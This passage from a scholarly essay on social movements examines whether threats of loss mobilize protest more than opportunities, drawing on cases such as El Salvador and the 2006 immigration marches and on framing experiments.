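The evidence is limited mostly because it relies on counts of militias by state. A state that has lost factories may have many militias even if the laid-off workers didn't join them. The number of groups founded also doesn't show how many people mobilized. Estimates of the armed militias' membership in the mid-1990s range from 20,000 to 60,000, a tiny fraction of the people who lived in places that were losing jobs and farms. Economic loss by itself also doesn't explain why the militias targeted the federal government. A worker whose plant had moved abroad could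 have blamed the company, the union or foreign competition, so the members' ideas about the government must be part of the explanation.

The study covers declines in manufacturing and family farming that took many years, but the people affected may have experienced them as a sudden threat rather than a gradual harm. A state can lose 2 percent of its factory jobs in a year because one town lost all of its factory jobs in a single day.

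### Threats may be too common

McCarthy and Zald set discontent aside as an explanation for mobilization because there is always plenty of it, and the same objection seems to apply to threats. Companies close plants every week, landlords raise rents, and legislatures consider bills that would leave some people worse off, but almost none of this leads to mass protest. Almeida accepts that people often don't mobilize against threats, and explains this partly by the uneven distribution of organizations, money and experience.

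The objection is correct that threats are insufficient, but a cause can matter a great deal without being sufficient. Suppose that 1,000 towns lose their main employer and 50 of them see large protests, while 10,000 other towns keep their employer and 50 of those see large protests. The rates are 5 percent and 0.5 percent, so losing the employer makes protest ten times as likely. Yet 95 percent of the closures lead to no large protest, so someone who studied only closures would conclude that people are remarkably passive. Someone who studied only the protests would find that half of them followed no closure.

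These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. For instance, Almeida cites Kalandadze and Orenstein's count of 17 major protests against electoral fraud between 1991 and 2005. To know how strongly fraud mobilizes people, one would also need the number of fraudulent elections that people did not protest. Threat theorists have recorded protests more thoroughly than they have recorded threats that nobody resisted.

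Many threats arise at a specific time, so they can help explain the timing of protest better than long-standing grievances can. This advantage shrinks as "threat" is defined more broadly. If the term includes any condition that might get worse, threats are present everywhere at all times, and the theory can't explain why protest happens when it does.

### A threat as an opportunity to avert a loss

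The other objection is that the threat and opportunity views may differ only in wording. If riders can save their bus line by protesting, they have an opportunity to save it. Any threat that people can do something about can be described as an opportunity in this way, and threats that they can do nothing about give them little reason to protest.

The algebra supports the critic up to a point. What a group gets from acting is

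stake × (chance of the better outcome if it acts − chance if it does not).

Suppose a town plans to scrap a bus line. The line has a 10 percent chance of surviving if nobody protests and a 40 percent chance if the riders do. In another town, riders want a new line, which has a 10 percent chance of being built without protest and a 40 percent chance with it. Protest raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points in both towns, so if the two lines are equally valuable, both groups of riders have equally good reasons to act.

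Tilly's formula would nonetheless give the two towns different scores. It counts the 90 percent chance of losing the old line if nobody protests, but the 40 percent chance of winning the new one if people do. The threat therefore scores more than twice as high, although protest would accomplish as much in each town. Because the formula leaves out how far action would reduce the danger, even an asteroid strike that protest could not prevent would get the highest possible threat score. Tilly and the sociologist Jack Goldstone later proposed a model that treats the chance of success separately.

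Even so, the distinction between "if we act" and "if we do not act" answers much of the objection. A researcher can ask what the group will have next year if everyone stays home. Riders in the first town will probably have less than they have now, so they face a threat. Riders in the second will probably have the same, so they have an opportunity. Anyone can check this difference, and prospect theory gives a reason to expect different behavior in the two situations even when protest would do equal good.

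A threat and a political opening can also occur together. The threat is what will happen without protest, while an opening, such as a newly divided town council, changes how much protest can achieve. In a study that Almeida describes, McAdam and colleagues examined 11 oil and gas pipeline projects that crossed 16 developing countries. Conflict arose most often where people faced both a threat, such as likely environmental damage, and an opportunity, such as a public consultation in which to object. This fits the algebra, since a large stake multiplied by almost no influence is still very little.

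The distinction works less well when it is unclear what people are comparing the future with. Suppose a government promises to raise pensions in January, then cancels the raise in December. Pensioners have lost nothing compared with their current pension, but they have lost a raise compared with what they expected. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so prospect theory can't predict which comparison the pensioners will make. Real cases are just as ambiguous. Tarrow counted the new free trade agreement among the political changes behind the Chiapas rebellion, but for a farmer who would soon have to compete with cheap American corn, it was a threat.

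A researcher can keep the argument from becoming circular by choosing the baseline before looking at who protested. Van Dyke and Soule's measures meet this standard, because anyone can count the factory jobs a state has lost without knowing where the militias formed. A vaguer threat, such as one to a community's "way of life", is much harder to measure in advance, and researchers are likely to notice it mainly where people have already marched against it.

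## The view that threats move only groups already organized

Scholars who stress organization argue that many threats meet no resistance because the people threatened have no group ready to act. Tilly similarly argued that a union member and a casual laborer differ in a slump because only the union member has such a group. Some of these scholars also think that openings and threats work in sequence, because groups build organizations while the authorities tolerate them and use those organizations once conditions worsen.

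Almeida makes two versions of the claim. The first is that a group needs at least a little organizational infrastructure before it can try to fend off a threat. The second is that threats produce stronger and longer-lasting protest where there is more infrastructure. The evidence for the second is much better.

### El Salvador, 1962–1981

The idea of a sequence comes mainly from *Opportunity Organizations and Threat-Induced Contention*, Almeida's 2003 article on El Salvador. Almeida used counts of protest events, archives and earlier histories to follow the country from 1962 to 1981, and identified two waves of protest. In the first wave, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, people mostly went on strike and marched for reforms. The second, in the late 1970s, was much more violent and ended in civil war.

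The army had ruled El Salvador since the early 1930s. In the 1960s it let opposition parties compete for town halls and seats in the legislature, and it gave unions and other associations more freedom. Salvadorans used these opportunities to build lasting organizations. Schoolteachers, for instance, founded a national union in 1965 and went on strike in 1968 and 1971.

The opening then closed, as the regime began a run of rigged elections in 1972 and troops fired on a student march in the capital in July 1975. Protest continued, which would not be expected if people protested only when openings appeared. The unions, student groups and peasant associations of the previous decade still existed, and many now joined militant coalitions. The teachers' union entered one in 1975 alongside peasants, students and slum dwellers. Members of these coalitions occupied churches and factories, and some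 later supported or joined armed groups.

This account explains why people may rebel when their chances look worse than they did ten years earlier. Organizations take a lot of work to set up but less to maintain, so a group that formed during a period of political opportunity can outlast it. An observer who compares protest only with the politics of the same year will miss the link to that earlier opportunity.

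El Salvador is a single case, and other things changed there too. Land grew scarcer in the countryside, and in 1979 revolutionaries in nearby Nicaragua overthrew a dictator, which must have persuaded some Salvadorans that they could win. A stronger test would add a country where fraud and repression were just as bad but no liberalization had come first.

Organization also gave people limited protection. Soldiers and death squads killed thousands of civilians in 1980. The repression pushed some Salvadorans into armed revolt but drove most of the others off the streets. By 1981 the big marches had all but stopped, though the guerrillas fought on for another decade.

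### Harm from staying home and harm from marching

In the Salvadoran case, "threat" refers to two kinds of harm, which Goldstone and Tilly (2012) separate in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, a chapter first printed in 2001. One is the harm a group expects to suffer if it does nothing, such as an eviction, and the larger this harm is, the more reason the group has to protest. The other is the harm the group expects the authorities to inflict if it does protest, such as a beating, which gives people more reason to stay home as it grows.

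Suppose a city council plans to demolish a shack settlement in which each household's home is worth $3,000. To keep free riding out of it, let the settlement decide as a body. A march would raise the chance of saving the homes by 20 percentage points, which is worth

0.2 × $3,000 = $600

to each household. If arrests and injuries are likely to cost a household $200, the settlement marches. If the police start beating marchers and the expected cost rises to $800, it stays home, even though the homes are in as much danger as before.

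Now suppose the settlement has a residents' association with a lawyer and friends in other settlements. The lawyer gets people out of jail sooner, which cuts the expected cost from $800 to $500. The friends bring enough extra marchers to raise the chance of saving the homes by 40 points instead of 20, so the march is worth $1,200. This settlement marches, while one without an association stays home, though it faces the same bulldozers and police. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how organization could determine whether people respond to a threat by protesting or by keeping quiet.

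Goldstone and Tilly use the example of South Africa in the 1980s, where opportunities and threats arrived together. Black unions had become legal, black school enrollment was rising, racial bars on jobs were disappearing and foreign support was growing. The government had tried to win over mixed-race and Indian citizens by giving them separate, subordinate parliaments, which made blanket repression harder to manage. Meanwhile, under a 1983 law, local councils raised rents, evicted tenants who fell behind and tore down illegally built shacks. The authorities watched militants more closely, and in July 1985 the government of P. W. Botha declared a state of emergency.

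Residents formed civic associations in many places in the early 1980s. The banned African National Congress and the Black Consciousness movement together created the United Democratic Front out of 575 organizations, and an overlapping coalition of trade unions formed in 1985. The government banned many community groups and detained thousands of activists without trial, but black mobilization accelerated.

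Goldstone and Tilly credit these well-connected organizations with coordinating the resistance. That seems right, although the South African case doesn't show which condition mattered most, because openings, threats and organizations all grew in the same few years. Salvadorans built their unions during a lull and later used them for defense, while many South Africans organized just as the rents were going up. So a threat can apparently help create the organization that resists it, at least where people have some legal room to meet.

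### Eleven pipelines

In the 2010 pipeline study that Almeida describes, McAdam and colleagues tested more systematically whether threat and opportunity work together, and found conflict mostly where the two coincided. Eleven projects are too few for most statistical methods, so they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome.

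In this method the researcher gives each case a score from 0 to 1 on each condition. A pipeline that would bring the host country almost no benefits might get 0.9 for threat. If its backers held only a token public consultation, it might get 0.3 for opportunity. Its combined score is the lower of the two, 0.3, so a project scores high on "threat and opportunity" only if it scores high on both. The researcher then checks whether projects with high combined scores also score high on conflict.

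The pipeline result is suggestive, but it rests on only 11 projects. Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 possible combinations, so many combinations will have one case or none. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a company that expects trouble has good reason to hold a consultation. A consultation also does some of what an organization does, by bringing the affected villagers together and informing them of the plan and who is behind it. The whole finding is therefore compatible with the view that organization is the deciding factor.

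### The marches of 2006

In December 2005 the US House of Representatives passed H.R. 4437, a bill that would have made it a felony to live in the country without legal status. Between February and May 2006 immigrants and their supporters marched against it in hundreds of cities and towns. Some rallies reportedly drew up to a million people, and Almeida counts the campaign among the largest American mobilizations in decades.

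The threat of loss is the obvious explanation, because the bill put millions of working people in danger of prosecution. The opportunity view also has some support. Those most at risk couldn't vote, and the party behind the bill controlled Congress and the presidency, but the Senate was considering a more generous reform, so the marchers had some reason to think Congress might still go either way.

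The threat and the Senate debate were both national, so neither explains why people marched in some places and not in others. Earlier organizing helps explain the difference. Bloemraad, Voss and Lee, whose 2011 study Almeida summarizes, found that the locations of the marches closely matched those of the 2003 immigrant freedom rides, a bus campaign for immigrants' rights. The rides came three years earlier, so the marches can't have caused them. However, the organizers of the rides presumably favored places with many immigrants, and those places might have seen marches in 2006 even without the rides.

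A smaller study by Mora partly avoids this problem by comparing four low-income cities in California's Central Valley that faced the same bill. The cities with denser activist networks before 2006 kept up their protests for much longer. Four cities is a very small sample, but the finding fits a plausible guess that an angry crowd may gather once with little help, while repeated marches need organizations to book parks, find buses and phone everyone again.

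Almeida's own research on thousands of local protests against free-market reforms in Central America supports the same conclusion. Municipalities were more likely to take part if they had labor associations, opposition parties and charities, or universities, government offices and highways. The state had paid for much of this, but not to help people protest. Martin and Dixon found that American workers resisted economic restructuring through strikes much more forcefully in states with stronger unions. That is less surprising, because calling strikes is a large part of what unions do.

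### Bills and raids

H.R. 4437 was unusually easy to organize against. It had a single source, it applied to millions of people at once, and it was not yet law, so opponents still had time to stop it. Immigration raids have none of these advantages. Agents arrive without notice and take particular people away, and the neighbors often hear of a raid only when it is over and a march can no longer prevent it.

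In *How to Sound the Alarms*, a review of research on Latino politics, Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz (2020) describe this contrast between large policy threats, which make mobilization easier, and small repressive ones, which make it harder. They criticize the field for concentrating on two episodes, California's ballot measures of the mid-1990s and the marches of 2006. People mobilized in both, so theories built on them predict more protest than occurs. The same flaw weakens the tally of fifty movements and the lists of protests against electoral fraud.

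Fear of deportation can drive people out of public life, including many who are in no danger themselves. The review describes "cautious citizenship", in which American citizens avoid officials so as not to expose relatives or friends. They may skip medical appointments, stay off public transportation, leave crimes unreported and keep away from their children's teachers.

Cruz Nichols and two colleagues argued that many citizens who are cautious in this way still join meetings and demonstrations, where they are more anonymous than in daily life. This is plausible, since people have to give an address at a clinic but not at a demonstration of half a million, though somebody has to organize the demonstration first.

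The amount of fear also seems to matter. Azab and Santoro found that Arab Americans with moderate fear were more likely to take part in politics, while those with high fear were less likely to. If this holds more widely, a moderate threat could mobilize a group that a severe one would deter. But the finding is a correlation, and taking part in politics may itself change how frightened people are.

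A later campaign suggests that organizers can sometimes give opponents of raids a clear target, as a bill does. In early 2013, activists and labor organizations launched Not1More against the deportations carried out under President Obama, which were approaching two million. These deportations were an agency's routine work, with no bill to defeat and no deadline. The organizers publicized individual cases, treated each deportation as an injustice to be stopped, and directed their demand at Obama. He had already used his executive power to protect some young immigrants, so asking him to do it again was realistic.

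In 2014 the Obama administration narrowed its priorities for deportation and announced protection for the undocumented parents of American citizens, but the courts blocked that protection before it took effect. Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz attribute the campaign's success to its pairing of a threat with an opportunity. Religious institutions, workers' groups and civil rights advocates also sustained the campaign, so it is equally an example of mobilization by existing organizations. It never drew crowds like those of 2006, which suggests that raids remain much harder to mobilize against, even with skilled organizers.

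### Why repression sometimes deters and sometimes inflames

Raids are one form of repression, which researchers have found sometimes reduces protest, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. In the settlement example, beatings only made marching more dangerous. In reality, they also give people a new grievance and can change what people think a protest is for.

*Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Ayanian, Adra and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research across psychology, sociology and political science. Much of it concerns anger and fear. Studies of protest in Egypt, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Hong Kong and Chile found that repression can increase participation by making people feel more wronged. Fear usually reduces participation. Among migrant domestic workers in Lebanon, it weakened the link between being angry and intending to act. But people who had been activists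 in communist Poland told interviewers that anger had helped them overcome their fear.

Organization may help determine which emotion prevails. In a study of activists in Hong Kong in 2019, exposure to police violence seemed to be associated with less fear. The researchers attributed this to the city's long tradition of pro-democracy protest, its strong civil society and the movement's wide support. However, they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and the study may have missed activists who left the movement because they were too frightened. Any survey of current activists has this second problem, because it leaves out people whom repression has already driven away.

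Repression can also lower people's hopes of winning without stopping them from protesting. Many activists in repressive countries care about strengthening the movement or showing solidarity, and the review reports that those who expected more repression often thought protest would do more for these aims. A calculation like the one for the settlement, which counts only the chance of getting what the protesters ask for, leaves out these reasons to protest.

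The kind of repression also matters. Open police violence gives its targets a common enemy, so strangers who have run from the same baton charge may feel that they belong together. Quieter methods tend to divide people. Governments portray protesters as foreign agents, set groups against each other, and plant informers so that activists distrust one another. South Africa's apartheid government gave some minorities better schools and housing than black citizens while still discriminating against them, which hindered a united opposition. The United Democratic Front had to overcome that division before it could coordinate action.

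A more authoritarian regime may even reduce the number of people who feel wronged. In representative surveys, Hungarians were less likely in 2018 than in 2010 to say that their society needed radical restructuring, although the country had become far more authoritarian in between. One interpretation is that people defend a system more when they depend on it more. But Hungary was recovering from a severe economic crisis in 2010, so part of the change may reflect a better economy.

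In *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, Finkel (2015) argues that resistance also depends on skill, which surveys of attitudes would miss. People who resist a violent state have to know how to recruit without being betrayed, hide documents and keep a group together after arrests. They learn this mainly by surviving *selective repression*, in which the state pursues particular individuals for what they have done. *Indiscriminate repression*, which falls on people regardless of what they have done, teaches much less. Finkel therefore expects large-scale repression to meet sustained resistance more often if some of its targets lived through selective repression earlier.

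Finkel tested the argument by comparing Jewish resistance groups in the Minsk, Kraków and Białystok ghettos under Nazi rule. Hersh Smolar, a leader of the Minsk underground, illustrates the mechanism. He had been a clandestine communist organizer in Poland before the war and had spent years in prison there. When the Germans came, he already knew how an underground cell worked.

The phoenix effect partly reverses the usual argument about organization, because a government that jails activists may break up their group while teaching its members the skills to build a better one. Evidence from three ghettos can't establish how common this is, and armed resistance depends more on secrecy than a march does. The effect also requires enough survivors. After a peasant uprising in 1932, the Salvadoran army killed at least 10,000 people, most of them indigenous villagers, and the countryside stayed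 quiet for decades.

### Uprisings with little organization behind them

Some uprisings seem to have had almost no organization, which is a serious problem for the claim that organization is necessary. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where the state tolerated no independent unions or parties and the opposition groups were small and new. Prisoners revolted even in Nazi death camps.

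The usual reply is that informal ties count as organization. Leipzig had no opposition party that could call out 70,000 people, but St. Nicholas Church held prayers for peace every Monday, so anyone who wanted to protest knew where and when to find others without having to join anything. The Occupy movement of 2011 prided itself on having no leaders or formal structure. Yet Vasi and Suh, whose work Almeida cites, studied the spread of its encampments across more than 900 American cities and found that universities and progressive communities had supplied meeting places and contacts between activists.

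This reply is reasonable for Occupy, where the researchers could look up which cities had universities, but it is risky as a general defense. Almeida's list of resources includes people, materials, technology, past experience and whatever sympathetic allies can provide. He moved outside allies to this list from the standard list of opportunities. Nearly everyone has neighbors, a phone and some memory of an earlier protest. If those are enough, no uprising could count against the theory, and "organization" has become too broad, as Goodwin and Jasper complained "opportunity" had.

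Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that organization can also hold people back. In their view, poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, and leaders who turn to building permanent organizations tend to waste the opportunity. A union with a building and a pension fund has something to lose from an illegal strike, while a few hundred angry laborers may not. Even if Piven and Cloward overstated the case, more organization does not always mean more protest.

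The weaker version of the view holds up fairly well against these objections. Organization makes people more likely to resist a threat and to still be resisting months later, but other things can sometimes have the same effect. In the settlement example, a new police chief who cut the expected cost of marching from $800 to $500 would bring out even the residents without an association, since the march was worth $600 to them. Something similar may have happened in Leipzig. By October 1989 Hungary had opened its border with Austria and the Soviet Union looked unlikely to send tanks, so a weekly prayer meeting may have been all the organization the marchers needed. Organization should then matter most where the police are harsh and there is no sign of a political opening. Testing that would require records of how organized people were before the threat arrived, including in places where nobody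 marched.

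## Do warnings of loss move people more than hopes of gain?

People reliably show loss aversion when they choose between gambles for money, but it is less clear that loss aversion makes them readier to protest, donate or phone a politician. Historical cases can't settle this, because no two movements differ only in whether their members stood to lose something or to gain it. Experiments come closer, because a researcher can warn one group of a loss, tell another about a possible gain, and count how many people in each group act. The results depend a good deal on whether researchers ask people what they would do or watch what they do.

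### What people say they would do

In *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances*, Bergstrand tested loss aversion alongside *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act that does the same harm. People found a loss more immoral, unjust and important than a missed gain, and they felt stronger emotions about it. They also expected more of the public to agree with them. That expectation could matter as much as the emotions, since many people join a protest only if they think others will. Harmful acts likewise drew stronger reactions than harmful inaction, and people more readily blamed whoever was responsible. Both losses and harmful acts increased people's stated willingness to take part in a campaign.

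The two biases are easy to confuse outside an experiment. When a council closes a clinic, residents suffer a loss and can see who caused it, whereas if the council never builds a clinic they want, they miss a gain and there may be no one in particular to blame. If closures bring out bigger crowds, this may be because of loss aversion, but it may also be because residents know who is responsible.

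Telling a researcher that you would join a campaign also takes no effort. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019) point out in *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* that people's intentions tend to predict their behavior only weakly.

### Letters to 9,000 women

In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick (2004) measured behavior. They worked with NARAL Ohio, an abortion-rights organization, to mail 9,000 women one of three letters chosen at random. The women were registered Democrats who had not joined NARAL but lived in the parts of Franklin County, Ohio, where it had the most members. About 7,700 of the letters reached their addresses.

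In the threat letter, NARAL warned that powerful members of Congress wanted to ban almost all abortions and that women would lose rights they had. In the opportunity letter, it described efforts in Congress to end waiting periods and extend insurance coverage, which would give women rights they lacked. Both letters described real legislation, which the control letter didn't mention. Every letter asked for a donation and came with a postcard to President Clinton for the woman to sign and send back.

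| Letter | Donors | Signed postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not, but the threat and opportunity letters differed by only one donor. Even the gap between the threat and control letters, 11 donors to 6, is weak evidence. It could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 17 tosses about one time in six. In Miller and Krosnick's own test, the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only when they counted just the differences in the direction they had predicted. The usual standard is 5 percent, counting differences in both directions.

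The opportunity letter did best on postcards, contrary to the prediction. Its advantage over the control letter is also significant only at the 10 percent level. But its lead over the threat letter, 0.6 percentage points, is about twice the standard error, making it the statistically strongest difference in the experiment.

Miller and Krosnick suggested that the women chose whichever action seemed useful. A lobbying group can fight a bad bill in Congress, while a sympathetic president can help a good bill that is already moving. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. If it is right, the women were responding to the chance to make a difference rather than to loss as such.

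The experiment may also have understated the effect of threat. NARAL opened even the control letter by stating that safe abortions were harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. The women had also probably received many such appeals before without giving, which may have led to what Miller and Krosnick call "threat fatigue". They speculate that threats may recruit new members but do less to keep them active.

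### Four experiments by telephone

Mann and his two colleagues ran larger tests and tried to make the loss message as strong as they could. In the first, callers phoned registered voters in Illinois, Michigan, New York and Pennsylvania on the weekend before the 2010 election. The researchers assigned about 25,000 people to each of two scripts, and callers reached about a third of them. In the positive script, the caller talked about improving the economy and enjoying clean air and water, while in the negative script, the caller talked about avoiding job losses and protecting clean air and water. The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

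A voter might forget a phone call by election day, so the other three experiments measured an action people could take immediately. Callers told people likely to support environmental causes that their governor wanted to change a pollution rule, and offered to connect them to the governor's office on the spot. The rule covered carbon pollution in one experiment and toxic waste from oil and gas production in the other two.

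| Experiment | People reached | Acted after positive script | Acted after negative script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, November 2010 | 17,117 | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| Carbon rule, December 2011 | 1,040 | 20.8% | 19.3% |
| Waste rule, January 2012 | 974 | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| Waste rule, April 2012 | 2,057 | 22.9% | 23.3% |

Only the January result is statistically significant. Three months later, callers used the same scripts on twice as many people from the same list, and the difference almost vanished. Across all four experiments, Mann and colleagues estimated that the negative script raised participation by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could easily be zero.

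The evidence against a large effect is stronger for voting than for calls to the governor. In the three call experiments combined, the negative script's estimated advantage was 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, which gives a plausible range of roughly −3 to +5. About 22 percent of people accepted the offer after the positive script, so the negative script could have produced somewhat fewer calls or a quarter more, an increase most campaigns would welcome.

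These experiments are also imperfect tests of threat against opportunity. In the carbon experiment, both groups heard that the governor wanted to overturn the rule. One group then heard what the state would gain by keeping it, and the other heard what the state would lose without it. Both groups therefore learned of the same threat in different words, since a person who hears that a strong rule keeps her water clean can work out what happens if the rule goes. Miller and Krosnick's letters described different bills, so they come closer to comparing threat with opportunity, though their numbers are much smaller.

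### When a warning discourages people

Some warnings seem to reduce activism. In *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, Levine and Kline (2019) found that arguments about losses from climate change could mobilize fewer people than arguments about gains from clean energy, even when people considered the loss arguments more persuasive.

Levine and Kline tested a warning about losses to health in emails asking women to sign a clean-energy petition, and in an online survey in which 526 Americans could join the climate group 350.org. In the survey, the warning discouraged people whose household had recently had a health emergency. Levine and Kline think the warning reminds such people how little they have to spare. Their related working paper, *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, describes people in this position as more concerned about the issue but less willing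 to spend scarce resources on it.

This fits the earlier example of the two villages, in which loss aversion magnified both the value of the land and the burden of marching. A warning can make a problem seem more important but also make people feel less able to bear the burden of acting on it.

But the survey result rests on small groups, with perhaps 60 to 80 people facing health troubles for each version of the message. The two versions also covered different topics. The loss version dealt with rising seas, floods and food shortages, and the gain version with cleaner air and water. Someone might reasonably think signing a petition will do more for local air than for sea level.

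If warnings fail because people feel helpless, pairing them with something achievable should help. An earlier experiment by Vasi and Macy suggested this, since people responded to a crisis message only when it came with assurance that their joint effort would count. The political scientist Vanessa Cruz Nichols took the idea further by pairing a threat with a separate opportunity. Her 2018 draft, *Rising to the Challenge*, describes two experiments with Latino adults in the United States.

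In the first study, about 1,000 people read one of four texts in the spring of 2016. One was an alert about a Senate proposal to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants, and another was an alert about a proposal to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. A third alert covered both proposals, and the fourth text was an article about messaging apps. Everyone could then send an electronic postcard to their senators.

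Neither the threat nor the opportunity alone led people to send more postcards than the article about apps did. The combined alert raised the chance of sending one by about 10 percentage points. It also made people slightly more likely to say they would march, although that effect is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

One reason for caution is that the postcard menu offered the same two proposals that the combined alert described. Readers of the combined alert had just heard about both, while everyone else had heard about one or neither. Cruz Nichols later ran a check in which every alert covered two issues at equal length, and the combined alert still did better. This addresses the concern that people were simply responding to more information, but it may not address the concern that the alert matched the menu.

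The second experiment is harder to interpret. In the fall of 2017, Cruz Nichols asked people to write about what in the immigration debate made them afraid, hopeful or both, while a comparison group wrote about something relaxing. The draft leaves out people who wrote almost nothing, which reduced the sample from 1,351 to 978. In that sample, writing about fear alone produced more postcards, but combining fear with hope had no clear effect. *Mixing Hope and Fear Mobilizes Latino Immigration Activism*, a summary of the article Cruz Nichols published in 2025, instead reports that combined appeals increased participation in both experiments, with 1,266 people in the second. The result may therefore depend on which people the analysis includes, so the first experiment is the better evidence.

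Research on emotions also offers some evidence that hope moves people to act. *For Black women, hope about race relations predicts costlier political action* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent study in which Black women who were hopeful about race relations were more likely to take demanding kinds of political action. This is a correlation, and taking part in politics may itself make people more hopeful.

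### The threat to repeal the Affordable Care Act

All these experiments used letters, calls, emails or short texts. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2023) studied what happened when many people really did stand to lose something. They interviewed 1,200 American adults in 2010 about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and re-interviewed them every two years until 2018.

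Republicans in the House of Representatives voted more than 50 times to end the Affordable Care Act, but while Obama was president they had no realistic way to do it. After the 2016 elections they held both houses of Congress and the presidency. The House voted for repeal again, and the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law.

By the fall of 2018, support for the law had risen by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, after adjusting for party, income and other differences. Strong Republicans still disliked it, but their average rating rose from about 3 to about 4. Support also grew more among people with incomes under $35,000 and among those who had said the law did little for their own access to care. Strong Democrats gave health care more weight in deciding how to vote, and strong Republicans gave it less.

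The panel is especially useful because it covers both the gain and the threatened loss of the same benefits. When the benefits arrived, opinion remained divided largely by party. When Republicans could take them away, that division softened somewhat. Loss aversion predicts this pattern, but the threatened loss was also easier to notice, because the benefits had arrived in pieces over several years while repeal was a single proposal that dominated the news. Mettler and colleagues think the threat worked partly by drawing attention to the law, and their data can't separate this effect from loss aversion.

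They also measured the threat by whether an interview took place in 2018, so anything else that had changed since 2016 could have contributed to the effect. Obama had left office, for example, and Congress had ended the law's requirement that people buy insurance. Opinions on immigration and Social Security spending showed no similar shift, which makes a general change in the public mood less likely but doesn't rule out changes specific to health care.

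Mettler and her colleagues measured opinions and voting priorities, so their study can't show whether the threat led people to protest. But they cite Andrea Campbell's research, which found that political participation among older Americans rose sharply when the Reagan administration proposed cuts to Social Security in the early 1980s. Poorer retirees responded nearly as much as richer ones, although they were less likely to belong to groups that could organize them.

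### Real threats and worded ones

The years of failed repeal votes show why a warning may do much less than a threat. Republican leaders had promised repeal since 2010, and until 2016 health care mattered about equally to the voting decisions of the two parties' supporters. That changed once the leaders had the power to carry out the promise. In Tilly's model, the possible loss stayed the same size but became far more probable. Changing how a phone script describes a loss does little to change how likely the loss is.

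A real threat also lasts for months, during which people talk to their neighbors and organizations call meetings. An experiment that compares separate individuals misses most of this. Suppose that news of a threat directly persuades an extra 1 percent of a town to protest, and that each new protester brings in another half a person on average. The total increase is then

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 percent,

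but an experiment on people who never meet would find only 1 percent.

This helps explain why messages have such small effects, but not why loss messages do no better than gain messages. Good news can also spread from friend to friend, and if it spreads as well as bad news, both effects grow by the same proportion. Real threats would have a larger advantage than threats described in messages only if alarm spread more easily than hope or attracted more organizers. Bergstrand found that people expect wider public support over a loss, which gives some reason to think alarm might do so.

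Studies of real protest have the opposite weakness and may exaggerate the effect of threats, partly because many of them start from cases of resistance, such as the 2006 immigration marches. Advocates also rarely spread bad news without hopeful news. Cruz Nichols points out that much research on Latino politics infers threat from the laws under debate where people live, without measuring which hopeful proposals they heard about at the same time. The effect attributed to threat in such studies may include the effect of those proposals.

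In earlier survey research that Miller and Krosnick describe, people who saw a threat of unwelcome policy change gave more money to interest groups, while those who saw an opportunity did not. But past donors tend to end up on mailing lists, and fundraisers fill their letters with warnings. Giving money may therefore increase people's sense of threat as well as result from it.

### What remains of the asymmetry

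Rewording a request as a warning doesn't reliably make people more likely to act on it. This doesn't mean that loss aversion plays no part in politics. In the incinerator example, a resident stays home even if the loss counts double, so an experimenter tracking attendance would see no sign of loss aversion. Loss aversion could matter more where people believe their own effort will change the outcome, which may be why pairing a threat with an opportunity looked promising in Cruz Nichols's first experiment.

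Tilly's broader suspicion that threats produce more collective action than opportunities of the same size remains plausible. The Affordable Care Act and Social Security cases both fit it, though neither compares a loss with an equal gain that arrived just as suddenly. His view doesn't depend only on loss aversion, since he also expected defense to be easier to organize, and a real threat often comes with a culprit and a date. The phone experiments changed only the wording and held these other factors nearly constant.

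A fairer test would compare towns that propose to close a clinic with towns that propose to open one of the same size. Researchers would choose the towns before any protests began and count the crowds in all of them, including towns where nobody came. If the closures drew much larger crowds, Tilly would be right about threats, but campaigners still couldn't expect to draw crowds that large by describing a new clinic as a loss averted.

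## Can an acute threat overcome free riding?

A worse threat gives a group a stronger shared reason to protest, but it may not give each member a strong enough reason to take part. Attending the incinerator hearing costs a resident $40 and raises the chance of stopping the plan by one in ten thousand, so a purely selfish resident would go only to prevent a loss of more than $400,000. That is 80 times the loss each resident faces. The risk of arrest raises this threshold. Under the harsher of the two sheriffs, attending costs $140, so the loss would have to exceed $1.4 million.

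A threat to people's lives can overcome free riding, at least in a small town. Suppose a plan would certainly kill everyone there, and a resident values survival at $10 million. If attending a protest raises the chance of stopping the plan by one in 10,000, attending is worth $1,000 to that resident, and even selfish residents go. In a country of 100 million people, one more protester might raise the chance of success by only one in 100 million. Protesting against the same threat would then be worth 10 cents.

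The result is very different for people who care even slightly about others. One more person at the hearing is worth $5,000 to the town as a whole. A resident who gives the neighbors' losses 1 percent of the weight of their own values that at about $50 and attends. If the loss were ten times as large, a weight of less than a tenth of 1 percent would be enough. The size of the town hardly matters, because in a larger town each person has less influence but more people benefit. A severe threat could therefore bring out people who are much less generous than the usual activists.

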